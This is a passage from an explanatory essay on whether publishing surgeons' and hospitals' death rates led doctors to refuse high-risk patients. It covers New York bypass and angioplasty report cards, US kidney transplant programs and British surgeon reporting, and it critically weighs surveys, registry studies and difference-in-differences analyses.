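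Refusals were more common among surgeons with less than ten years in practice, those who did fewer than 100 cases a year, and those who divided their time between heart and other chest surgery. Shahian and colleagues see a possible benefit, because patients declined by an inexperienced surgeon may end up with a better one. The pattern also resembles Fong's model, in which surgeons avoid risk when their standing is insecure but not once they have an established record. The survey did not follow the refused patients, so it can't show how many reached a better surgeon or how many had no operation.

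The people who answered also had a stake in the matter. Many surgeons disliked the reporting system, and claiming that it hurt patients was an effective way to attack it. But it is embarrassing to admit, even anonymously, to having turned away a sick patient to protect one's own score.

### Did patients have to leave the state?

If New York's surgeons were refusing patients, some of those patients might have gone elsewhere. Omoigui and colleagues looked for them in 1996 at the Cleveland Clinic, a large heart center in Ohio. According to Shahian and colleagues' summary of the study, the clinic did bypass operations on 482 New Yorkers between 1989 and 1993, about 96 a year, compared with 61 a year from 1980 to 1988. Over the same period, referrals from other states fell. The New Yorkers also had a higher predicted risk of death than patients referred from any other area.

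This study, which critics often cite, is weak evidence. New York published its first hospital results in 1990, so they could hardly have affected referrals before 1991, yet the study counts 1989 and 1990 among its five "after" years. The predicted risk of the New York patients changed little between 1989–90 and 1991–93, and many of them came from places with long-standing ties to the clinic. Over the five years, 74,359 New Yorkers had bypass surgery. Even if the report cards caused the entire increase in New Yorkers going to Cleveland, that was about 35 extra patients a year, or one in every 430.

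Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, looked at all out-of-state hospitals instead of one, using national data from Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers most Americans aged 65 and over. Among elderly New Yorkers who had bypass surgery, the share who had it in another state fell from 12.5 percent in 1987 to 11.3 percent in 1992. The patients who left were not noticeably sicker than those who stayed, and fewer of them had diabetes. The data end only a year after *Newsday* named the surgeons, but a later study by Hannan and colleagues, which Shahian and colleagues describe, also didn't find large numbers of patients leaving. In 1999, 10.4 percent of New York's Medicare bypass patients had their surgery out of state, compared with 10.5 percent in the rest of the country.

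These figures make it very unlikely that New York sent many of its bypass patients away. They can't show whether a patient who was refused in New York never had a bypass.

### The patients missing from the figures

Defenders of the program also point out that more high-risk patients were having bypass operations. The number of New Yorkers who had the operation with a predicted risk of death above 7.5 percent rose from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992. That was an increase of 73 percent, while the number of low-risk patients rose by only 11.4 percent. At first sight, these figures seem to show that surgeons were not avoiding high-risk patients.

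Part of the rise could come from hospitals recording more risk factors, which would make the same patients look sicker, although the state's audits found no significant difference between the risk that hospitals reported and the risk in the medical records. A bigger problem is that we don't know how many high-risk patients were candidates for surgery. More people across the country were having bypass surgery, so the number of high-risk candidates may have been growing too. The 1,391 patients might have been nearly everyone who could have benefited or only two-thirds of them.

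Death rates among patients who had surgery are even more misleading. Suppose that of 1,000 candidates for surgery, 900 are ordinary patients with a 2 percent chance of dying if they have the operation. The other 100 are very sick, with a 15 percent chance of dying with the operation and 30 percent without it. The table shows what happens if surgeons refuse 40 of the very sick patients.

| | Deaths after surgery | Death rate after surgery | Deaths among refused patients | Total deaths |
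|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons operate on all 1,000 | 33 | 3.3% | 0 | 33 |
| Surgeons refuse 40 very sick patients | 27 | 2.8% | 12 | 39 |

A registry of operations would show an improvement from 3.3 to 2.8 percent but would omit the six additional deaths. If the 40 patients had instead been so ill that surgery made their chances worse, refusing them would have saved lives, and the registry would have shown the same kind of improvement.

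To see which patients surgeons refused, researchers need a list of patients that starts before the surgeon's decision. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* used such a list from a single heart unit. It found that 12.8 percent of the patients other doctors referred to the unit did not have an operation. The surgeons judged two-thirds of these patients, or about one in twelve of all those referred, too risky. The patients who had no operation were significantly more likely to die over the next two years, but nobody can tell how they would have done with surgery. Many of them had low scores on the standard risk formula, so the surgeons must have considered something the formula did not capture.

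In 2003, New York began collecting data at an earlier stage, through a database of patients who have a diagnostic catheterization, the test in which doctors thread a tube to the heart to look at its arteries. The University at Albany lists identifying barriers to care as one purpose of the database. Eighteen hospitals take part. The database started more than a decade too late to show what surgeons did when the state first published their names.

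Shahian and colleagues conclude that the observational data do not show compelling evidence of avoidance in heart surgery, though they add that aggregate data may not reflect decisions about individual patients. Their caution is reasonable, but most of the studies they reviewed included only patients who had the operation. Those studies can rule out some dramatic changes, such as the disappearance of high-risk patients from New York's operating rooms, but not a moderate number of refusals. In August 2026, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues still wrote in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* that avoidance of high-risk cases "may" accompany the benefits of publication.

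The better tests start with everyone who had the disease. Peterson and colleagues did this in part of their study and found that elderly New Yorkers who had a heart attack became more likely to have a bypass operation after the program began. Among heart attack patients aged 65 to 70, the share who had one rose from 3.4 percent in 1987 to 8.4 percent in 1992, according to Shahian and colleagues. The problem of the missing patients doesn't affect this finding, which is good evidence against a general fall in access. However, the national rate rose similarly, and the average for all heart attack patients could rise even if fewer of the sickest had the operation.

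### Following heart attack patients instead

To separate sick patients from healthy ones, Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 through 1994 on almost 1.8 million elderly people who had heart attacks and nearly a million who had bypass surgery for any reason. Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' and hospitals' death rates in November 1992, so they compared both New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country.

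Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons have time to turn patients down. A heart attack is an emergency, and almost everyone who survives the first minutes goes to a hospital, usually the nearest one. A report card on surgeons can therefore change who has bypass surgery, but it should not change who has a heart attack. If bypass patients become healthier while heart attack patients do not, the likely reason is that doctors have changed whom they operate on.

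Dranove and colleagues measured how sick patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission. Between 1990 and 1994, the average for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania fell by 7 percent, from $4,850 to $4,511. In all other states it was almost unchanged, rising from $3,657 to $3,660. For heart attack patients, the average rose by 8.5 percent in the two report-card states and 9.4 percent elsewhere. So in New York and Pennsylvania, bypass patients became healthier while heart attack patients did not.

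Differences between hospitals or a nationwide trend could explain part of any such change. The researchers therefore compared the change in the two states with the change in other states (a difference-in-differences approach) and adjusted for each hospital's size, type and location. They found that, because of report cards, the patients who received bypass surgery were 4 to 5 percent healthier by this measure. There was no such fall in severity among heart attack patients.

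They then followed the heart attack patients for a year and divided them by whether they had been hospitalized in the year before their heart attack. The roughly 29 percent who had been count as the sicker group. The table gives the estimated effect of report cards on each group, including the effect on angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked heart artery with a catheter instead of operating. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's report cards began to influence doctors, 1991 or 1993.

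| Effect per 100 heart attack patients, within a year | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass operation | 0.8 to 1.4 more | almost no change |
| Had an angioplasty | 1.0 to 1.7 fewer (could be chance) | 1.5 to 1.7 fewer |
| Returned to the hospital with heart failure | 0.2 fewer | 2.1 more |
| Returned to the hospital with another heart attack | 0.1 to 0.2 fewer (could be chance) | 0.4 more |
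| Died | 0.1 to 0.4 more (could be chance) | 0.4 to 0.8 more (the lower figure could be chance) |

Healthier patients had more bypass operations and benefited slightly. Sicker patients did not have more bypass operations, but they had fewer angioplasties and worse health outcomes. Treatment slowed in both groups, with fewer patients having a catheterization within a day of arriving at the hospital. Hospital costs rose for both. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

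This also explains why Peterson and colleagues found better access to surgery in New York. The average chance of a bypass operation after a heart attack rose 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more there than in other states, but healthier patients accounted for the whole increase.

The evidence that surgeons refused sicker patients is less direct than the conclusion suggests. In the main estimates, report cards left sicker heart attack patients about as likely to have a bypass operation and made healthier patients more likely to have one. A clear drop for sicker patients appears only in a comparison with three nearby states, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. Relative to those states, the bypass rate fell by about 1 percentage point among sicker patients and rose by the same amount among healthier ones. This comparison may well be fairer, because medicine in New York is probably more like medicine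 in New Jersey than in Wyoming. But it relies on far fewer patients, and the rise in hospital costs is no longer statistically significant.

The harm to sicker patients is also surprisingly large. Report cards reduced angioplasties by fewer than two per 100 of these patients but increased hospital readmissions for heart failure by about two per 100. The lost angioplasties could not account for all the additional heart failure cases, even if each would have prevented one. Dranove and colleagues acknowledge that other, unobserved changes in treatment probably contributed. They suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive procedures for sick patients. New York also added a reporting system for angioplasty in 1991, which could explain part of the fall in that procedure.

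Critics have focused on the measure of illness, which is a patient's hospital costs in the year before the heart attack. Shahian and colleagues call it idiosyncratic, and it is crude. About 70 percent of the patients had no such costs, so someone with a badly failing heart who had stayed out of the hospital counts as no sicker than someone in good shape. A crude measure would usually make a difference between the groups look smaller. It would create a false difference only if the link between past hospital costs and true illness changed in New York and Pennsylvania just as the report cards were introduced.

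Something else may also have affected heart care in those two states at the same time. Dranove and colleagues checked whether New York and Pennsylvania were already following different trends from other states before the report cards, and most of the main results held up. They also found no sign that report cards had affected the number of heart attacks. Still, two states is a small sample for a general conclusion.

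### Refused, or sent to a better surgeon?

Report cards may instead have steered the sickest patients to more skilled surgeons. We can't distinguish this from avoidance using the bypass figures alone, because a hospital ends up operating on healthier patients in either case.

Dranove and colleagues again studied heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily refuse. If sick patients were seeking out certain hospitals and healthier ones were going to others, the patients within each hospital should have become more alike. They became roughly 2 to 5 percent more alike compared with other states.

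The researchers used teaching hospitals as a rough stand-in for high-quality hospitals. Among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, the average severity of illness fell by between a tenth and a fifth at other hospitals but stayed about the same at teaching hospitals. Among heart attack patients, it rose substantially at teaching hospitals and did not change significantly elsewhere. So report cards seem to have shifted more of the sickest patients to the hospitals best equipped to treat them. But sicker patients did worse overall, whereas better matching alone should have improved their outcomes.

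Later evidence from New York shows similar matching among individual surgeons. Glance and colleagues (2007) studied 57,150 bypass patients treated by 189 surgeons at 33 hospitals between 1997 and 1999. According to *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients*, a summary from the federal agency that helped fund the work, the researchers estimated each patient's risk of death from 30 factors and measured each surgeon's quality by the ratio of actual to expected deaths. For every 10-percentage-point rise in a patient's risk, the surgeon's ratio was 0.034 lower. Riskier patients tended to have better surgeons, even within the same hospital.

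The effect is real but small. For a patient with a 15 percent risk of death, a surgeon whose ratio is 0.034 lower reduces that risk by about half a percentage point. Part of the effect may also come from how surgeons record risk. Healthcare Economist's *Are high-quality cardiac surgeons less likely to operate on high-risk patients* (2007), a blog post broadly favorable to the study, notes that some apparently excellent surgeons may just be upcoding their patients' risk. Upcoding would produce the same pattern, because it raises a patient's recorded risk and improves the surgeon's ratio. The post also suggests that the best surgeons may be near the end of their careers and care less about their scores. If so, younger surgeons who started their careers under report cards might behave differently when they become the best in the field. Burack's survey, in which newer surgeons were more cautious,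 is consistent with this.

The agency's title overstates the finding. Glance and colleagues asked whether good surgeons avoid high-risk patients more than bad surgeons do, and found the opposite. Both groups could still have been refusing some of these patients, and the pattern would have been stronger if bad surgeons refused more of them. The study also includes only patients who had surgery, and it cannot measure a change because it has no data from before 1990. It shows that high-risk patients who had surgery did not end up with the worst surgeons, which is reassuring about the quality of their care, but it does not show how many others went without surgery.

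### Race as a substitute for risk

A surgeon who wants to avoid high-risk patients has to guess who they are, and may rely on a stereotype. Werner, Asch and Polsky tested this in *Racial profiling* (2005). They reasoned that if doctors believe Black and Hispanic patients are more likely to do badly, a report card gives doctors a reason to operate on fewer of these patients, whether or not the belief is true of a particular patient.

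One study compared changes in bypass surgery rates in New York with changes in other states. After the report cards appeared, the gap between white and Black patients widened by 2.0 percentage points more in New York than elsewhere (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 3.4), according to Shahian and colleagues. The gap between white and Hispanic patients widened by 3.4 points (0.8 to 5.9). Because the study compared how often each group had surgery, it could include patients who never had an operation, but it could not observe the surgeons' reasons. Referring doctors may have sent fewer minority patients to surgeons, or white patients may have benefited sooner as bypass surgery expanded.

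Mukamel and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about New York. They compared patients' surgeons before and after publication and found that report cards may have helped minority patients get access to the best surgeons, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities*. The two findings are compatible, because Black patients who had bypass surgery may have had better surgeons than before even as Black patients fell further behind white patients in their chances of having the surgery.

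## Did other medical report cards have the same effect?

Doctors can avoid hard cases more easily in angioplasty than in bypass surgery. A bypass operation is usually planned, and a surgeon who refuses to do one has to send the patient to someone else. But when someone arrives with a heart attack, a cardiologist often has to decide within minutes whether to perform angioplasty, which opens the blocked artery with a catheter. If the cardiologist decides against it, the patient stays in the hospital and gets drugs, or perhaps surgery later, and the decision looks like ordinary medical judgment. So if report cards make doctors avoid hard cases, the effect should be easier to find in angioplasty than in bypass surgery.

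### What cardiologists said about angioplasty

New York has published death rates for individual angioplasty cardiologists since 1994. For *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (2005), Narins and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 186 cardiologists in the report for 1998–2000, and 120 replied. Of those, 95 (79 percent) agreed that publication had, in certain instances, influenced their decision on whether to treat a patient. Those 95 were just over half of all the cardiologists in the report, including those who didn't reply.

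*Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates* (Robeznieks, 2005) reports that the statement respondents agreed with referred to critically ill patients with a high expected death rate, such as those in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood. Of the respondents, 47.5 percent strongly agreed. The survey is therefore much more informative about the most dangerous cases than about routine ones.

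Also, 83 percent of respondents agreed that patients who might benefit from angioplasty may not get it because of the report cards. This is an opinion about the whole state, and it doesn't show how many patients went without. About 85 percent thought the report cards' risk adjustment was too weak to keep doctors from being punished for taking on risky procedures, and the same share disagreed that death rates accurately measure a doctor's quality.

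William Van Slyke, deputy commissioner of New York's health department, read the survey differently. In HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients* (2005), he suggested that the 79 percent of doctors had simply avoided a procedure that was too risky for their patients. But the statement was about the effect of knowing that the figures would become public, and a doctor who thought only of the patient should have disagreed with it. Van Slyke was right that the answers don't show the decisions were bad, since a cardiologist who gave up on hopeless procedures because of the report card would also have agreed.

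A New York heart surgeon, O. Wayne Isom, told Robeznieks that doctors who are uncomfortable with high-risk patients should refer them to colleagues who are comfortable treating them. This is sensible for a planned procedure, but a patient in shock may not survive the transfer.

Blumenthal and colleagues later surveyed cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts. In *A Survey of Interventional Cardiologists' Attitudes and Beliefs About Public Reporting* (2018), 65 percent of those who replied said they had avoided an angioplasty at least twice because a bad outcome might hurt their published results. The procedures were medically indicated, according to *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018), a summary from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where several of the researchers worked. Only 149 of the 456 cardiologists replied, and if none of the others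 had done the same, the true figure would be 21 percent. Two refusals in a career could also be a tiny share of a cardiologist's patients. The survey was funded by Abiomed, which makes heart pumps for very sick patients and so has a commercial interest in doctors treating them.

The survey also suggests that colleagues add to the pressure from a doctor's own worries. Of the respondents, 59 percent said colleagues had sometimes or often pressed them to avoid an angioplasty because the patient might die. More experienced cardiologists were less likely to report avoiding patients, which matches what Burack found among bypass surgeons.

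### States with and without report cards

*Public reporting and case selection for percutaneous coronary interventions* (Moscucci, Eagle and colleagues, 2005) compared 69,048 angioplasty patients at 34 hospitals in New York with 11,374 at eight hospitals in Michigan, which had no public reporting. Patients in shock made up 2.56 percent of the Michigan group and 0.38 percent of the New York group. That is about 290 patients at the eight Michigan hospitals and about 260 at the 34 New York hospitals.

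New York's death rate after angioplasty was 0.83 percent, compared with 1.54 percent in Michigan. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, because New York's cardiologists had treated healthier patients.

That doesn't prove that they turned the others away. The study included only people who had angioplasty, so it can't show how many patients in shock came to each state's hospitals. Other hospitals may have sent their sickest patients to the eight Michigan hospitals, and the data came from two databases that may have used different definitions of shock.

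Apolito and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by starting with patients already in shock, whatever treatment they later had. Their study, *Impact of the New York State Cardiac Surgery and Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (2008), covered 545 Americans in a registry of heart attack patients with shock, 220 of them in New York. The New Yorkers were older but otherwise no sicker. After adjustment, their odds of having an angioplasty were about half those of patients in other states, as were their odds of having the X-ray test that shows where the arteries are blocked. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) This suggests that doctors often decided against angioplasty before they had looked at the arteries.

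In New York, 14 percent of patients had bypass surgery, compared with 15 percent in other states, but the New Yorkers waited 101 hours for it after shock set in, compared with 10 hours elsewhere. These groups were small, and only about 31 of the New Yorkers had the operation. But delaying surgery can protect a surgeon's score just as refusing it can. A patient who dies while waiting is not counted in the surgeon's figures, and one who survives four days of shock has already shown some resilience.

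The largest studies came later and used hospital records of everyone admitted with a heart attack. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues compared Medicare patients in three states with report cards (New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania) and seven nearby states without them in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (2012). In 2010, 37.7 percent of heart attack patients in the reporting states had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7 percent in the others. Among patients with shock or cardiac arrest, the figures were 41.5 and 46.7 percent. The gap was slightly larger for patients with the type of heart attack that usually means a complete blockage and needs immediate treatment (61.8 and 68.0 percent).

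States can differ in many ways besides their report cards, so the study's results for Massachusetts, which introduced reporting during the study period, are more informative. Joynt and colleagues compared 2002–2004, before reporting took effect, with 2006–2010.

| Share who had angioplasty | Massachusetts, before | Massachusetts, after | States without reporting, before | States without reporting, after |
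|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attack patients | 40.6% | 41.1% | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Patients with shock or cardiac arrest | 44.2% | 43.9% | 36.6% | 44.8% |

PCI rates in Massachusetts hardly changed, although MDedge's *Use of PCI for MI Drops With Public Reporting of Patient Outcomes* and much of the later discussion describe the result as a decline there. Rates rose in the other states, especially for patients with shock or cardiac arrest. Report cards may have discouraged Massachusetts cardiologists from treating sicker patients while doctors in the rest of the region learned to do so. Or Massachusetts, with its many teaching hospitals, may have started ahead, and the other states caught up. The table fits both explanations, so it can't show whether report cards caused the difference.

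### Did more patients die?

Joynt and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths. Within 30 days of the heart attack, 12.8 percent of patients had died in the reporting states and 12.1 percent in the others. The researchers suggested that cardiologists might have given up procedures that would have been futile, or avoided patients they could have helped, but they couldn't determine which from their data.

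The study probably couldn't have detected the harm either. The reporting states did five fewer angioplasties per 100 patients. Even if each missing procedure would have cut that patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, a large benefit, the overall death rate would rise by only half a point. The study found a larger difference, 0.7 points, and even that wasn't statistically significant.

Waldo, McCabe and colleagues (2015), in *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality*, did find more deaths in states with public reporting. They studied 84,121 heart attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and six neighboring states between 2005 and 2011. In New York and Massachusetts, the two reporting states, the adjusted odds of having an angioplasty were 19 percent lower overall and 42 percent lower for patients with shock or cardiac arrest. The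 odds of dying in the hospital were 21 percent higher.

Among patients who had an angioplasty, the odds of death were 29 percent lower in the reporting states, and among those who didn't, they were 30 percent higher. A report card on angioplasty would show only the first figure. The important result is the higher death rate for all patients combined, because the difference between the two groups could appear even if avoidance killed no one. Moving the sickest patients from the treated group to the untreated one would produce it even if angioplasty could not have saved them.

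That result also has a weakness, because Waldo and colleagues counted only deaths in the hospital, and the longer patients stay, the more of their deaths happen there. Patients may well have stayed longer in the reporting states. Among people with cardiogenic shock in the same years and national database, the median stay was 12 days in New York and Massachusetts and 9 days in nearby states (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019, *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory*). Joynt and colleagues made a fairer comparison by counting deaths within 30 days wherever they happened, but their patients were nearly all elderly. There is therefore better evidence that report cards reduced angioplasty for very sick patients than that this reduction led to more deaths.

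### Did the treated patients become healthier?

If cardiologists in reporting states avoid high-risk patients, the ones they treat should be healthier than average. Cavender, Joynt and colleagues (2015) checked this with 1.3 million angioplasties from 2009 to 2011 and found that patients in reporting states had about the same predicted risk of death as patients elsewhere. This finding seems to contradict the earlier comparison with Michigan.

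Upcoding, or recording patients as sicker than they are, could reconcile the two findings. Cardiovascular Business' *PCI use drops in states with public reporting* describes an editorial on the 2012 study in which Moscucci suggested that upcoding could explain why deaths might look better than predicted. If it happened, cardiologists could have been treating healthier patients who looked just as sick on paper. But nobody has shown that it happened on the scale needed, and the Cavender result may instead mean that avoidance was too rare to change the average.

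After Massachusetts publicly named hospitals with unusually high death rates, the predicted risk of death among their angioplasty patients fell by 0.25 percentage points, or 18 percent, compared with other hospitals. McCabe, Joynt and colleagues (2013) reported this in *Impact of public reporting and outlier status identification on percutaneous coronary intervention*, which followed 116,227 patients in the state from 2003 to 2010. Upcoding can't explain the drop, because it would have raised the predicted risk. Ambulance crews and referring doctors may have sent the sickest patients elsewhere, but the hospitals' own caution seems at least as likely.

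### A treatment that nobody scores

The report cards cover angioplasty and bypass surgery, but they might also make doctors more cautious about treatments the cards don't cover, as Dranove and colleagues suspected. Singh and colleagues tested this with mechanical circulatory support, machines that take over some of the heart's work. They compared New York and Massachusetts with five nearby states that had no reporting, using records of 13,043 hospital stays for cardiogenic shock between 2005 and 2011.

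In the reporting states, 31.9 percent of patients got mechanical support, compared with 35.4 percent elsewhere. When the researchers matched 2,982 patients in the reporting states with similar patients in the others, the rates were 32.2 and 36.4 percent. After further adjustment, they concluded that patients in the reporting states had half the odds of getting support and 19 percent higher odds of dying in the hospital.

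The reported halving of the odds of mechanical support is hard to trust. On their own, the matched percentages imply odds about 17 percent lower, so most of the reported effect comes from the final statistical model. Another problem is that the study counts the heart-lung machine, which surgeons use during open-heart operations, as mechanical support. Even after matching, 18.5 percent of patients in the other states had bypass surgery, compared with 10.1 percent in the reporting states. That difference is twice as large as the difference in mechanical support and could account for all of it. If so, the result mostly reflects the already known decline in bypass surgery, which the reporting states do score.

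The deaths also don't fit well with the idea that public reporting made doctors more cautious about unscored treatments. Among patients whose shock followed a heart attack, those in the reporting states got less support but were no more likely to die. The additional deaths were among patients who had not had a heart attack, few of whom would have been candidates for angioplasty. Some other difference between the states probably contributed. Reporting may still have made doctors more cautious, but this study gives little reason to think so.

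### Transplant programs under threat of closure

Survival rates for US organ transplant programs have been published since 1991. Every six months, a national registry compares the number of deaths and failed organs within a year of transplant at each program with the number its model predicts. Patients and private insurers can use the reports to choose a program, and Medicare and the national transplant network can use them to decide which programs to investigate. During the years covered by the main studies, a program that kept failing Medicare's test could lose its Medicare funding, and many would have had to close without it.

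*Effects of High-Risk Kidneys on Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Program Quality* (Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues, 2016) describes the test that both overseers used until late 2014. The overseers flagged a program if its failures were more than 1.5 times the predicted number, exceeded that number by more than three, and were unlikely to be due to chance. A program with five predicted failures could have eight without a flag, but a ninth might bring one.

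Kidney transplant programs tended to shrink after receiving low ratings. *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume* (Schold, Buccini and colleagues, 2013) covered 203 adult programs from 2007 to 2009. The 46 programs rated low at least once, meaning that survival was significantly worse than predicted, went on to do 22 fewer transplants on average, while the others did 8 more. The low-rated programs also cut back on kidneys that had spent a long time on ice. Programs without a low rating were more likely to increase their share of kidneys from older or less healthy donors.

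Some of this was probably not the programs' choice. The low-rated programs lost privately insured patients in particular, perhaps because insurers read the reports and sent their customers elsewhere. A program in trouble may also lose surgeons, or decide to do fewer operations until it finds out what went wrong.

The waiting lists are more revealing because they include people who never got a transplant. *Does greater scrutiny of transplant centers create disparities for the sickest patients?* (Medical Xpress, 2016) summarizes a later study, led by Schold, that followed 315,796 people waiting for a kidney between 2007 and 2014. Low-rated programs removed patients from the list at a rate about 60 percent higher than other programs, even after adjusting for patients' age, health and similar factors. The patients they removed were less likely to die afterward than those removed by other programs.

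The patients whom low-rated programs took off the waiting list died less often than those removed by other programs, so it looks as if the low-rated programs removed some people who were not too ill for surgery and whom another program would have kept. A similar pattern might appear if the regulators' visit prompted programs to update an outdated list and some of the patients they removed had recovered or moved away. But for those who still needed a kidney, removal could mean years more of dialysis.

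Transplant programs that avoided high-risk kidneys may not have improved their scores by doing so. Many transplant doctors believed that accepting these kidneys would get their programs flagged, and hospitals were discarding a growing number of donated kidneys partly for this reason. Snyder and colleagues, most of whom worked for the registry that produces the reports, tested that belief at 229 programs. High-risk kidneys did fail more often, but the model used to adjust the results predicted this well. Programs that used many of them were no more likely to have poor adjusted results than programs that used few. When the researchers added a rule that a program also had to do badly on its low-risk or its high-risk kidneys alone to be flagged, they flagged the same 30 programs.

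They then simulated what would happen if programs transplanted the kidneys they were discarding. The scores hardly changed. The simulation assumes that a discarded kidney would have done as well as a transplanted one with a similar risk score and donor age. That may be too optimistic, since the surgeons who rejected it may have seen something the risk score left out. Even so, doctors seem to have overestimated the danger to their programs' scores. Their fear still affected patients, because doctors act on what they believe about a score, even if they are wrong.

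The transplant network has since changed its rules more than once. From December 2014, it flagged a program if there was more than a 75 percent chance that its true failure rate was over 1.2 times the predicted rate, or more than a 10 percent chance that it was over 2.5 times the predicted rate. A year later, its board set up a group to look for ways of judging programs that would not discourage them from using high-risk organs. In July 2022, the network replaced one-year survival with two measures, according to Malamon, Ho and colleagues (2023) in *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance*. One covers the first 90 days after the transplant, and the other covers the rest of the year for organs that have lasted that long. A program can now see whether its failures come from the operation and the period just after it or from later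 care, but it is still scored on survival and so still has a reason to protect its score.

### Britain's named surgeons

Britain began publishing surgeons' results after an inquiry into the deaths of children who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In 2003, the heart surgeons' professional society listed surgeons by name but reported only whether each had met its standard for first-time bypass operations. According to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, surgeons met the standard if their death rate was within the 99.99 percent confidence interval around the national average, which an average surgeon would almost never miss by chance. The *Guardian* then used the Freedom of Information Act to get surgeons' actual death rates from hospitals and published them.

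*UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* recounts that the society published figures for every consultant who performed adult heart surgery in 2004, and that health officials later called for similar reports in ten specialties. Leivaditis and colleagues noted in 2026 that Britain is still one of the few countries to name surgeons and give their death rates.

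Some British doctors admit to avoiding high-risk patients. Samer Nashef, a heart surgeon at Papworth Hospital near Cambridge, reported a survey of 115 specialists in his book *The Naked Surgeon*. According to CTSNet's *One in Three Heart Surgeons Refuse Difficult Operations to Avoid Poor Mortality*, 30 percent, or about 35, said they had recommended treatment without surgery to high-risk patients to avoid a poor rating. That figure would include a surgeon who had done it only once, although the headline suggests a habit. The admission is still damaging, because a patient who hears a surgeon recommend drugs will assume that drugs are the better treatment and has no reason to ask another surgeon.

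In London, by contrast, Kelham, Wragg and Jones saw no sign that cardiologists became choosier about angioplasty patients after Britain began publishing cardiologists' results by name in 2012. Their 2019 paper, *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, summarizes their group's study of more than 120,000 London patients treated between 2005 and 2015. Over the decade, the patients became older and sicker, and more of them were in shock or had just survived a cardiac arrest. Deaths within 30 days had been rising before the results were published and fell by 35 percent afterward.

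This is good evidence against a large retreat from high-risk patients, but it could have missed a smaller one. Over the same years, London's cardiologists moved from mostly planned procedures to mostly urgent ones, which would make the average patient sicker even if the cardiologists had begun to turn away the sickest. The study also left out anyone who didn't have an angioplasty, just as New York's bypass registry left out anyone who didn't have surgery. Better evidence would come from counting everyone who reached a London hospital in shock and comparing the share treated before and after 2012.

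Kelham and colleagues suggest that British doctors may feel less pressure because patients in the National Health Service have less choice of doctor than Americans do. But they acknowledge that people having a heart attack don't choose their cardiologist in either country, and that there is little evidence that patients use the reports at all. American doctors may be more worried about what hospital managers, insurers and colleagues will think.

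### What makes avoidance more likely

Being able to refuse patients easily is not enough to make doctors avoid them. Joynt and colleagues found no gap in angioplasty rates between reporting and nonreporting states for the less urgent type of heart attack, in which the artery is usually only partly blocked. Cardiologists could have put off these angioplasties with less risk of criticism than in an emergency, but they had little reason to, because the procedure seldom kills such patients. The gap appeared in emergencies, where patients were more likely to die after an angioplasty.

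The size of the risk seems to matter more. In the data that Singh and colleagues used, 45 percent of patients with cardiogenic shock in the reporting states died in the hospital. In the comparison with Michigan, the average death rate after angioplasty in New York was 0.83 percent. At those rates, one patient in shock adds as much to a cardiologist's expected deaths as 54 average patients. A perfect formula would allow for this, but if a formula put the patient's risk at 30 percent instead of 45, the error would equal the entire risk of 18 average patients. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention*, a British study, warns that cardiologists who take on such patients may wrongly appear to be poor performers, and that cardiologists who realize this will be anxious to avoid these patients. New York eventually stopped counting patients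 in shock in its published angioplasty results.

One death affects a hospital's score less than a doctor's, because a hospital has more patients. Singh and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals instead of individual doctors for patients in shock, but there is little evidence that this makes doctors less likely to avoid risky patients. In Massachusetts, where the state publicly named hospitals with unusually high death rates, cardiologists were about as likely to report avoiding patients as in New York, where each doctor has a published death rate. The comparison is rough, because 52 percent of the Massachusetts doctors answered the survey, compared with 25 percent in New York. Transplant programs also share a single score among all their surgeons, and they still seem to have removed patients to protect it. When a whole hospital has a score, each cardiologist's risky patients affect their colleagues'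 score too, and more than half of the cardiologists in the 2018 survey had felt pressure from colleagues.

Penalties probably strengthen avoidance, and the threat seems to matter most to those closest to being penalized. Kidney programs with poor ratings cut back while the others grew, and the Massachusetts hospitals that took easier patients were the ones the state had just named. Fong's model predicts this behavior for a surgeon in the "hot seat". But regulators penalize only those with bad results, so we can't compare penalized programs with equally bad ones that nobody penalized. A program that finds that too many of its patients are dying might be right to take simpler cases for a while, even with no regulator watching. But it would then have good reason to help its other patients get onto another program's list, instead of just removing them from its own.

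## Did report cards also improve care?

A surgeon can turn away some high-risk patients and still get better at operating on the rest. Defenders of report cards usually cite New York first, where deaths after bypass surgery fell quickly once the state started collecting results.

### Deaths fell in New York, and elsewhere too

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues, 1994) covered all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery alone at the state's 30 heart surgery hospitals from 1989 through 1992. In-hospital mortality fell from 3.52 to 2.78 percent. The risk-adjusted rate fell 41 percent, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent, and the researchers thought the program had played a significant role in the decline.

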